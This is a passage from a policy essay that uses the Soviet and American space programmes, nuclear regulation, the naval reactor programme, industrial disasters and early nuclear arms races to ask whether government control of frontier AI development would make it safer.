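The officials were less open about the training. On 23 March Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was in an isolation chamber in Moscow. The air in it was half oxygen, at reduced pressure. He removed some medical sensors, wiped his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol, and threw it away without looking. It landed on a hot electric ring and caught fire. The fire spread to his woollen suit, and the doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the door. Bondarenko died eight hours later.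 The Soviet press first mentioned him in 1986.

### Soyuz 1

By the spring of 1967, no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had completed ten crewed Gemini missions. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, wanted a success, as did Dmitri Ustinov, the Party secretary responsible for space. May Day was approaching again. Korolev had died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin had taken over the bureau. Mishin planned to dock two new Soyuz spacecraft in orbit and have two cosmonauts crawl outside from one to the other.

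NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* describes three attempts to test the Soyuz without a crew, all of which went badly. In November 1966, the first ship used up the propellant in one of its steering systems and could not hold steady when its braking engine fired.

The second never left the ground. Its rocket shut down at ignition in December, and workers returned to the pad to make it safe. About 27 minutes later the escape system, designed to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, fired by itself and set the rocket alight, killing one man. Engineers had tested the system three days earlier, but with the spacecraft's tanks empty, so they had not discovered the fire risk.

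The third uncrewed Soyuz came down on the frozen Aral Sea in February 1967 with a hole in its base. A crew would have died as the cabin's air escaped through the hole, because Soyuz cosmonauts did not wear spacesuits during descent.

Mishin's engineers strengthened the heat shield, where the hole had started, and reasoned that a cosmonaut could have corrected most of the other faults by hand. When Mishin then asked the designers of each system whether it was ready for a crew, most said yes. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, told a government meeting in March that he expected success. On 15 April he wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident but had no weighty grounds to object. Robert Lund of Thiokol was in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch.

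Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One of his two solar panels stayed folded, leaving the ship short of power, and a sensor needed to orient it did not work. The commission cancelled the second launch and tried to bring him home. After an automatic attempt failed, Komarov turned the ship by hand, using a procedure that no cosmonaut had practised, and got it out of orbit. The new heat shield held, but the main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve did not inflate, and the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres per hour.

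Prudnikov had worried about the wrong part, but he was right that the ship needed another uncrewed flight. Such a flight would probably have exposed the parachute fault without killing anyone.

The official inquiry concluded that air pressure inside the container had jammed the parachute against the walls, an effect that four drop tests had missed. Siddiqi thinks a rough coating inside the container is a more likely cause. Workers had baked a protective coating onto the spacecraft, apparently without covering the parachute containers, and some of it had settled inside. Those who knew kept quiet to protect themselves. When Chertok looked into this in the early 1990s, he found no one alive who remembered why the covers were missing. Mishin still believed in 1990 that someone had packed the parachute badly. If the coating was to blame, the second Soyuz had the same fault, and going ahead with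 the full plan would have killed four people.

It is hard to say how much the leaders caused this. Mishin complained in 1990 that ignorant officials had always hurried him, but he denied that any of his colleagues had approved a system they doubted. Participants have continued to deny that Brezhnev or Ustinov explicitly ordered an early flight. Siddiqi argues that such an order was hardly needed, because senior designers could lose their jobs if the leaders grew tired of waiting.

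Secrecy encouraged more dramatic versions, as Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* points out. In one, Komarov fell to his death cursing the officials who had sent him. Siddiqi rejects the reports that he screamed, and Komarov sounded calm in his last messages. The Space Review quotes him telling Gagarin during the flight that he felt excellent. Another story, which is doubtful and depends mainly on a former KGB officer's memories, is that Gagarin and the engineers listed 203 faults in a memo that the KGB suppressed, and that Komarov flew only to save Gagarin, his backup, from having to go. Mishin was among those who recommended the launch, despite a rumour that he had opposed it.

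The Soviet Union corrected its mistake. Engineers redesigned the parachute container and flew several more Soyuz ships without crews before another cosmonaut went up in October 1968.

### The N1

The N1 was the Soviet counterpart of the Saturn V, the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. Korolev won approval for a giant rocket in 1960, but the Soviet Union did not commit to a Moon landing until more than three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal in May 1961, according to Smithsonian magazine. The N1 programme was then supposed to make up the lost time.

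The N1's first stage had thirty engines, compared with five on the Saturn V. If each engine had a 99% chance of working, all thirty would work on only about 74% of flights (0.99^30). The designers accepted this because the rocket could fly with a few engines missing. A control system called KORD would shut down a failing engine and the one opposite it to keep the thrust balanced. This works only if the failure stays in one engine, and damage from a fire or a burst pipe can spread to others.

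The Soviet Union never bolted down the N1's first stage and fired all thirty engines together, which was the obvious way to look for such problems. NASA ran this test on every Saturn V first stage. No stand at the Soviet launch site could have withstood the force, and the tight schedule discouraged building one, according to Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025). The first stage was also too big to transport whole by rail. The engines could not be fired twice, so the factory tested a sample from each batch and installed the rest untested.

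In January 1969 General Aleksandr Kurushin, who commanded the launch site, refused to agree to the first launch because the rocket and ground equipment had so many defects. Members of the State Commission pressured him, and he backed down.

| Launch | Result |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | KORD wrongly shut down two healthy engines at the start. A fire in the tail then damaged its wiring, and it shut down the other 28 after about 69 seconds |
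| 3 July 1969 | The rocket rose about 200 metres, fell back and destroyed the launch pad |
| 27 June 1971 | The rocket spun out of control and broke up within a minute |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage exploded after about 107 seconds, shortly before it was due to finish its work |

Ustinov had demanded that engineers speed up the second launch, and they had no time to make all the changes they wanted after the first. The second launch took place 13 days before Apollo 11 left for the Moon. The rocket exploded with the force of roughly 250 tons of TNT, but killed nobody because the launch crew had kept well away. Survivors of the 1960 disaster had evidently taught their colleagues to keep their distance, even though they could not discuss the disaster in public.

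The following evening, cosmonauts attended a reception at the American embassy in Moscow with Frank Borman, who had flown around the Moon on Apollo 8. The cosmonauts said nothing about the explosion. After Apollo 11 landed, Soviet officials claimed that their country had never intended to send people to the Moon. Soviet readers first learned otherwise from a newspaper article in August 1989.

Deadlines help to explain the failures of 1969 but explain the later ones less well. The Americans had already won the race to the Moon by then, and Soviet engineers had nearly two years to prepare the third rocket, but they still did not fire the whole first stage on the ground. This omission had more to do with money and with decisions made years earlier than with deadlines. The project cost 4.5 billion roubles, about $5 billion at the official exchange rate, while Apollo cost about $25 billion. The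 official rate is a poor guide to what roubles could buy, but it probably does not account for the whole gap.

In April 1969 Mishin gave Brezhnev further reasons for the programme's poor results. He said there were too few subcontractors, the factories were badly organised and careless about quality, and workers had no material incentive to do good work. These problems affected the whole Soviet economy, so they are weak evidence about a government programme that can buy from private companies, as NASA did.

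### Rivals with the same owner

The N1 had thirty engines partly because its two most important designers, Korolev and Valentin Glushko, had stopped working together. Glushko, the country's leading rocket engine designer, had known Korolev since the early 1930s. During Stalin's purges the authorities forced them to denounce each other, and they later worked together in a prison for engineers.

Korolev and Glushko fell out over propellants. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust for each kilogram but has to stay extremely cold. Glushko preferred chemicals that can sit in a tank for months, like those in the R-16. The military wanted missiles it could keep ready to fire, and Glushko's last attempt at a large oxygen engine had ended in repeated explosions on the test stand. Neither would give way, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had never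 built one for a rocket. Glushko began a much larger engine for a rival Moon rocket, the UR-700, which nobody ever built.

Vladimir Chelomei, another chief designer, conceived the UR-700 and developed it in parallel with the N1 (Moon Hoax Debunked, *The real conspiracy*, 2017). He also supplied the Proton rocket for a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. By April 1969, the version of the Proton needed for that project had failed on seven of its thirteen flights. The Soviet Union was therefore paying for two Moon programmes and designs for two giant rockets, with far less money than the Americans spent on one programme and one rocket.

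Siddiqi compares this system to a market in which the state owned both the buyers and the sellers. Each chief designer ran a large organisation that needed a steady supply of contracts. To get them, designers exaggerated what their rockets could do, promised unrealistic dates, and warned that only they could match the Americans. They also sought political patrons. Chelomei employed Khrushchev's son, and Yangel's bureau was in the city where Brezhnev had been the regional Party secretary. Officials often approved several proposals for the same job because they lacked the knowledge to choose between them or were afraid of offending a designer's patron.

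Some of the deadlines therefore came from designers. A leader who demanded a launch by a certain date might only have been repeating what a designer had promised in order to beat a rival.

Aschenbrenner's proposed merger of AI companies might therefore not end the domestic race. Former competitors inside a national project could still fight over computing power and senior posts, and each would have a reason to promise a more capable model sooner. The merger would work as he hopes only if someone in charge could choose one plan and make the others accept it. A government can do this, as NASA showed in 1962 when it chose one method of reaching the Moon after a long internal argument and built its Moon programme around it.

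Competition also had benefits. Chelomei's Proton eventually became reliable and launched Soviet space stations for years after the N1 was cancelled. In 1974 Glushko replaced Mishin as head of Korolev's old bureau and stopped work on the N1 when two more rockets were almost ready to fly. He later developed his own giant rocket, the Energia, which used liquid oxygen.

### Apollo 1

The Americans had a political deadline too, since Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s. To meet it, NASA had to start work on an advanced version of the Apollo spacecraft before it had finished and tested the first version, according to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*.

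On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in one of the earlier ships, on top of an unfuelled rocket. NASA did not class the test as hazardous. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical fault, and killed all three men. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even in good conditions the crew would have needed about 90 seconds to get out.

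NASA's review board reported in April that it could not identify the exact source of the fire, but it criticised the wiring, the amount of flammable material in the cabin, and the lack of any quick way out. NASA replaced much of that material, designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA and the Soviet Union both flew their next crews in October 1968.

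The Apollo 1 review board was not independent. The director of a NASA research centre led it, and most of its members worked for the agency. Some outside pressure came from Congress. In 1965 a NASA review had harshly criticised the spacecraft's manufacturer, North American Aviation, for delays and poor workmanship. Senator Walter Mondale heard about the review from a journalist and raised it at a public hearing a month after the fire. NASA's administrator, James Webb, did not know it existed. No Soviet official had to face similar questions about Soyuz 1.

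Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership* recounts that after Komarov's death, Webb asked whether the two countries could have saved lives by knowing more about each other's plans. He did not know about Bondarenko's death, the most obvious case in which sharing information might have saved lives. A small flame in oxygen-rich air had killed Bondarenko behind a door that took minutes to open, and a similar combination killed the Apollo 1 crew six years later.

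News of Bondarenko's death might have helped NASA, but probably not much. Its engineers already knew that oxygen feeds fires, and two American navy divers had burned to death in an oxygen-enriched chamber in 1965. But NASA had flown all its Mercury and Gemini crews in pure oxygen without a fire, and people had come to trust the practice. The death of a trainee cosmonaut would have strengthened the case of anyone still worried.

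The Apollo fire was world news, but the publicity did little to make Soviet spaceflight safer. In March 1967 Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet programme would fly only when it was sure of success. He implied that haste had killed the Americans and that his own country did not suffer from it. Komarov died less than seven weeks later.

NASA also gambled. In 1968, partly because of reports about Soviet technology, it changed Apollo 8 from a flight around the Earth to one around the Moon, which left four months to prepare, according to PBS. The Saturn V had flown only twice, and on the second flight two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. Engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground, and Apollo 8 succeeded. If it had failed, historians would probably describe the decision to send it to the Moon much as they now describe the decision to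 launch Komarov.

Government ownership cannot explain the difference between the two programmes, because governments ran both. Differences in testing and funding explain more of why only one reached the Moon. The evidence on openness is less clear. The Soviet Union fixed its parachutes after a secret inquiry, while a public American inquiry in 1967 did not prevent the Challenger disaster. But openness gave outsiders a chance to find out what managers had missed or ignored. An American AI project would still answer to Congress, but if its accidents were classified, a senator in Mondale's position might never hear of them.

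## Are government operators safer than private ones?

A fair way to test whether government operators are safer is to compare public and private organisations that do the same job under the same rules. This is possible for American power stations, hospitals and waterworks, which towns, states and companies all run. Nobody can make this comparison for Moon rockets, so we cannot tell from the accidents in the race to the Moon whether private companies would have done better.

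### Who breaks the rules more often?

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private operators under two environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power stations and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Public bodies owned 11% of the power stations and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water systems that each served at least 10,000 people, and 89% of these systems were public. They estimated the effect of public ownership, controlling for size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, state, and year.

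| Type of violation | Public operators compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the clean air rules | 20% more likely |
| Contaminated or wrongly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Missed tests or reports on drinking water | 29% more violations |

All four differences are statistically significant, but some are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power stations and hospitals broke a clean air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The gap in missed tests and reports is the most informative, because whether staff take samples on time depends almost entirely on management, whereas a river can become polluted through no fault of the waterworks.

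Regulators also seemed to treat public offenders more gently. When power stations and hospitals broke clean air rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine the public ones than the private ones. They took formal action against public water systems slightly less often than against private ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain both patterns through politics. A company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. The public pays any fine on a public body, and a regulator cannot close a town's only waterworks. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

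The study does not prove that public ownership caused the violations, because public hospitals and waterworks may take on the hardest jobs. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers included every type of large air polluter. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation. Most of the public operators were also local, and a town waterworks has little in common with a national AI laboratory. But regulators would probably be more reluctant to punish another part of the state if the offender were a project that the president considered vital to national security.

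### Reactors under new owners

Breaking an environmental rule rarely causes a catastrophe, so nuclear reactors are a closer comparison. From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with state-regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. She looked at unplanned shutdowns and similar disturbances, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. On all of these measures the sold reactors seem to have done at least as well as the others, and probably better, even though they produced considerably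 more electricity. Her explanation is that an idle reactor is very expensive for an owner paid only for the power it sells, so good maintenance pays for itself.

Private companies owned most of the reactors before the sales too, so this evidence does not compare state and private operators. It shows at most that a stronger profit motive need not make a reactor more dangerous. Even that result is less certain than it looked, because Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai found a much smaller improvement when they reanalysed the emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. The improvement was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Neither side found that the sales had made reactors less safe.

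Hausman did not conclude that the market could replace regulation. The law limits what an owner must pay after a nuclear disaster, so the owner has too little reason to prevent one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, since otherwise an owner could neglect maintenance without losing sales. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. This is some evidence that regulators matter, although the correlation cannot show that the longer reviews were the reason.

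### The nuclear navy

The US Navy is the best example of a state running a dangerous technology well. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded its reactor programme, Naval Reactors, in 1948 and directed it for almost 34 years. By 2003 the programme was responsible for 103 reactors, as many as the entire American civilian industry had. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) credited it with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, where one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year.

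Rickover's third successor, Admiral Frank Bowman, described the programme's methods to Congress after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia. Like Rickover, he personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join. New engineers at headquarters spent months in training, including two weeks at a working reactor. Many stayed for their whole careers, so the designer of a part might still be responsible for it years later. Engineers facing a problem first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then considered cost and schedule. Anyone who disagreed could have their case put directly to the director (Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). If nobody disagreed, managers had to look for objections themselves.

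The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, longer than most presidents, and Congress has written the job's powers into law. Naval Reactors also studies accidents at other organisations. From 1996 it gave a seminar on the Challenger disaster to more than 5,000 of its staff, and in May 2003 it gave the same seminar to 45 senior managers from NASA.

The Navy also learned from a disaster of its own. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the probable sequence. A pipe joint failed and let in seawater, which short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the air pipes. The Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the same type. At its last overhaul the shipyard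 had checked 145 of them, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard, which would mean more than 400 substandard joints across the submarine.

Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, which aims only to keep water out of a submarine and ensure it can resurface. Workers must sign records of the material, construction and testing of every part that matters for this. The Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was. The engineers who set the technical standards, the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and the office that audits the work belong to separate organisations, and any of them can stop a certification. Every year staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

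The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the Scorpion, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. This comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier submarines were primitive. An accident in 2005 is stronger evidence. The submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, which tore open its bow and killed a sailor, but it still reached the surface.

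### What the Navy's safety costs

Naval Reactors asks for more time or money when it needs them, and it usually gets them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that SUBSAFE was also relatively protected from budget pressure, unlike NASA's safety work. Both programmes therefore depend on politicians who are willing to keep funding accident prevention even when no accidents occur.

Another drawback was the power Rickover accumulated. He decided who could serve on a nuclear ship and which reactors the Navy would develop, and few officers could safely oppose him. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy. He also preferred proven designs. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the 1950s, but Rickover replaced it with the water-cooled type that the fleet has used ever since. This caution would be hard to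 copy in an AI project whose purpose was to build systems that nobody has built before.

Even the Navy's standards slipped. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had encouraged complacency and that staff had begun to treat SUBSAFE's requirements as goals. For decades, until 2017, a metallurgist at a private foundry falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, and the signed records did not reveal the fraud.

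The record of 5,500 reactor-years also leaves out the 228 people who died on the Thresher and the Scorpion, because neither loss counts as a reactor accident. On the Thresher, the procedures that protected the reactor after a shutdown also made it slow to restart when the submarine needed power to climb. The Navy later introduced a faster restart procedure.

Military discipline alone does not explain the Navy's success. The US Army had a small reactor programme in the same period, and in January 1961 its SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded and killed all three operators. Its design meant that pulling a single control rod out too far by hand could start a runaway reaction.

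### The Atomic Energy Commission

SL-1 stood on land belonging to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, writes that from then on the commission had to make nuclear weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from radiation. The commission tried to make reactors safe without rules so strict that they would hold back the industry, according to the NRC's *History*.

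When those aims conflicted, the commission often put safety second. A study for the commission in 1957 estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1965 scientists updated the study for the larger reactors that companies were planning and raised the estimate to as many as 45,000, but the commission did not publish the update until 1973. It also assured people living downwind of its bomb tests in Nevada that they were in no danger. In 1990 Congress set up a fund to compensate those who had developed cancer.

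The US Atomic Energy Commission first tried, within the agency, to separate regulating the nuclear industry from promoting it. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved his staff to a separate site in 1963, but they still answered to the same five commissioners, who also promoted the industry. In 1973 the commission asked Congress to separate the two roles by law. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. A different agency took over research and development (Wellock and Boyle 2025).

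The 1954 nuclear law made one agency responsible for both promoting nuclear energy and overseeing its safety, an arrangement Congress ended in 1974. The National Interest (2025) still recommends that law as a model for AI, because it gave companies clear central rules and encouraged commercial development.

Separation did not guarantee safety either. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the NRC opened. A regulator can also lose its independence. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

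### Adam Thierer's case against state control

In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform called the commission a cautionary tale and recommended light regulation instead of nationalisation. He is right about the commission's record, but Congress responded to it by creating a separate regulator rather than leaving safety to the market.

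Adam Thierer makes a broader argument in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market research group. He argues that when officials control a technology, companies put their effort into pleasing those officials, and competition and new ideas suffer. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run the board, concluded that it protected airlines from competition at passengers' expense, and helped to abolish it. Thierer says that federal licensing of broadcasters and telephone companies did similar damage.

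These examples show that governments are often bad at choosing prices and products, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. The airline example is especially hard to extend to safety, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the board, regulated safety during the board's last two decades. When Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, it left the FAA's strict safety regulation in place, and flying continued to get safer.

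Thierer could accept much of this, since he prefers generally applicable regulation to state ownership. But he also describes how regulators come to identify with the companies they oversee, and this could happen to a safety agency too. A regulator that depends on a few large AI companies for its information, and wants its country to beat China, might be slow to stop any of them.

### When private companies police themselves

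Companies have caused some of the worst industrial disasters, usually where the authorities were weak or had delegated their oversight. In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business, and Indian state institutions were among the other shareholders. Managers had switched off the refrigeration that should have kept the chemical stable, and other safety equipment was out of service or too small for the leak. A Union Carbide team had warned of serious hazards two years earlier, but the local factory inspectors lacked the staff and expertise to force repairs. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,800 to more than 15,000.

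The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The well belonged to BP and was weeks behind schedule. On the day of the explosion, the crew misread a test result that showed the well was not sealed. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, policed safety but also sold drilling leases and collected royalties on the oil, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The government broke up the agency after the spill.

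Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey said they had perceived potential undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could crash about fifteen more times over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

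Governments delegate safety checks because the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. The same is true of frontier AI, where developers do most of the safety testing themselves. Nationalisation would bring those people into government, but they would still be checking their own work.

### Who should be able to stop the work?

Many of these cases suggest a need for an independent safety authority, a body that can stop an activity and does not answer to the people responsible for its schedule. NASA had safety offices before both Shuttle disasters, but they did not meet this description. In 1990 federal auditors found that the offices at its field centres got most of their money from the projects they were supposed to check. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, with NASA and its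 contractor holding the others. NASA had made no such change by the time Columbia was lost.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that a separate technical authority be responsible for the Shuttle's safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. According to SpaceNews, the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, wanted a permanent process because he expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months, when managers might no longer step in to help.

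The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks each Air Force rocket before launch. About 2.9% of those launches had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The Air Force was launching different rockets and probably paid for more testing, so the independent check may explain only part of the gap.

Naval Reactors complicates the principle, because the same director is responsible for designing the reactors and for their safety. As director, Bowman told Congress that he did not want a separate safety department imposing its views on everyone else, because he worried that other engineers would stop treating safety as their own job. He did keep a small group of safety analysts to check that his own staff were not getting used to dangers. The Navy's fleet commanders, who want their ships at sea, cannot overrule the director on reactor safety.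 Safety decisions are therefore independent of the people with the most urgent deadlines, though not of the people who design the reactors.

An independent regulator is also of little use without expertise. The Bhopal inspectors did not answer to Union Carbide, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether its plant was safe. An AI safety authority would have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more than governments normally do.

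### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, however well they are run. One is interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can fail and interact. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

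Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory implied. They found leaders who put safety first, several people checking each important step, constant training, and junior staff with real authority. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Their account became known as high-reliability theory.

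The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group. The armed forces had discipline, money, many layers of backup and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But he found a long series of dangerous incidents in the military's records.

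On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He raised the alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

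In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the American radar station at Thule in Greenland. Bombers patrolled there partly to prevent false alarms, by reporting whether the station still existed if its communications failed. If the aircraft had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack, and could have mistaken the accident for one.

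Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Safety competed with readiness for war, and units often hid their mistakes or blamed individuals, so the organisation learned little. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that somebody stopped every one of these incidents before it led to war. That is a fair point about Volk Field, where the officer did his job, but it is less convincing about Thule, where the aircraft happened to come down in a different place.

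The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used both theories. It thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA should aim for, and it took Perrow's work as a warning against relying on ever more layers of protection.

Complexity and coupling do not depend on who owns a system, so nationalising an AI company would not by itself change either. Frontier AI is complex in Perrow's sense, because developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did. Its coupling depends on how it is used. OpenAI could stop a training run for days without causing an accident, but AI agents working on thousands of computers might do serious damage before anyone noticed.

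### How much does a clean record prove?

Sagan's findings show why the absence of a disaster can be misleading. If the chance of an accident in each trial is p, the chance of having none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at the usual 95% confidence level after n trials without an accident. For large n, this limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

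| Record without an accident | Highest risk it does not rule out |
|---|---|
| 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger | about 1 in 8 per flight |
| 5,500 naval reactor-years | about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year |
| 30,000 trials of any kind | 1 in 10,000 per trial |

With 103 reactors in service, an annual accident risk of 1 in 1,800 per reactor would mean an accident about every 18 years. The true risk is probably much lower, but that judgement is based on the Navy's designs, training and inspections, because its operating record is too short to show it.

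The accident record does not prove that the US Navy operates reactors more safely than private companies do. By 2003, America's civilian power reactors had run for roughly 3,000 reactor-years with one major accident, at Three Mile Island. If both groups had the same risk per reactor-year, there would be about a 35% chance that a single accident would happen at a civilian reactor (3,000 of the combined 8,500 reactor-years).

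Researchers sometimes count smaller events instead of disasters, as Hausman did with shutdowns and fires. These counts are useful only if the smaller events have the same causes as disasters, and sometimes they do not. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting executives were congratulating the crew on seven years without an accident that cost anyone a day's work. That record showed the crew could avoid injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, but it was very little evidence that the well was safe.

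Survival alone is weak evidence that a risk was small. Thierer relied on such evidence in *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023) when he called the philosopher Bertrand Russell very wrong. In 1951 Russell had feared that human life would end within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. But if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 61% chance of avoiding one until 2000. Russell may well have been too pessimistic, and a world government would have brought dangers of its own.

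An AI developer would have even less evidence. To show from its record alone that a release carried less than a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, it would need about 3,000 harmless releases of equally dangerous systems. Developers release frontier models only a few at a time, so neither a company nor a government could build up such a record before it had to decide whether the next model was safe.

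## Do state programmes start or worsen arms races?

A country's safety record leaves out the danger its programmes create abroad. When a government takes charge of a technology, rival governments learn that it considers the technology decisive. They may start their own programmes or try to stop the first one. In two of the most important cases of the twentieth century, the United States raced against rival programmes that barely existed.

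### Races against nobody

Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they believed, reasonably, that Germany was building one. The German army had started a project in 1939. But in June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany kept only a small reactor project. The US Army took over the American work that summer and spent three years racing to build a bomb before Germany, which was no longer trying to build one.

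In November 1944, an American intelligence team found strong evidence among German physicists' papers in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard that there was no German bomb and left the American bomb project. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb two months later.

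By then the Manhattan Project had helped to start a different race, with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had run a small atomic programme since 1943, with help from their spies, and Stalin gave it the highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. Someone would have built a bomb eventually, but without the fear of Hitler, perhaps no government would have paid for one until the 1950s, possibly after Stalin's death in March 1953. Nobody can know whether his successors would have accepted international control of a weapon that did not yet exist.

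The second mistake came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The rocket that carried it could also carry a warhead to America. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles within two or three years, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged this belief. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who was working on how to deter a surprise attack at the RAND Corporation, did not join its pension scheme because he doubted that he would live to collect the money.

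Satellite photographs disproved this "missile gap". In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg later put the true number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty.

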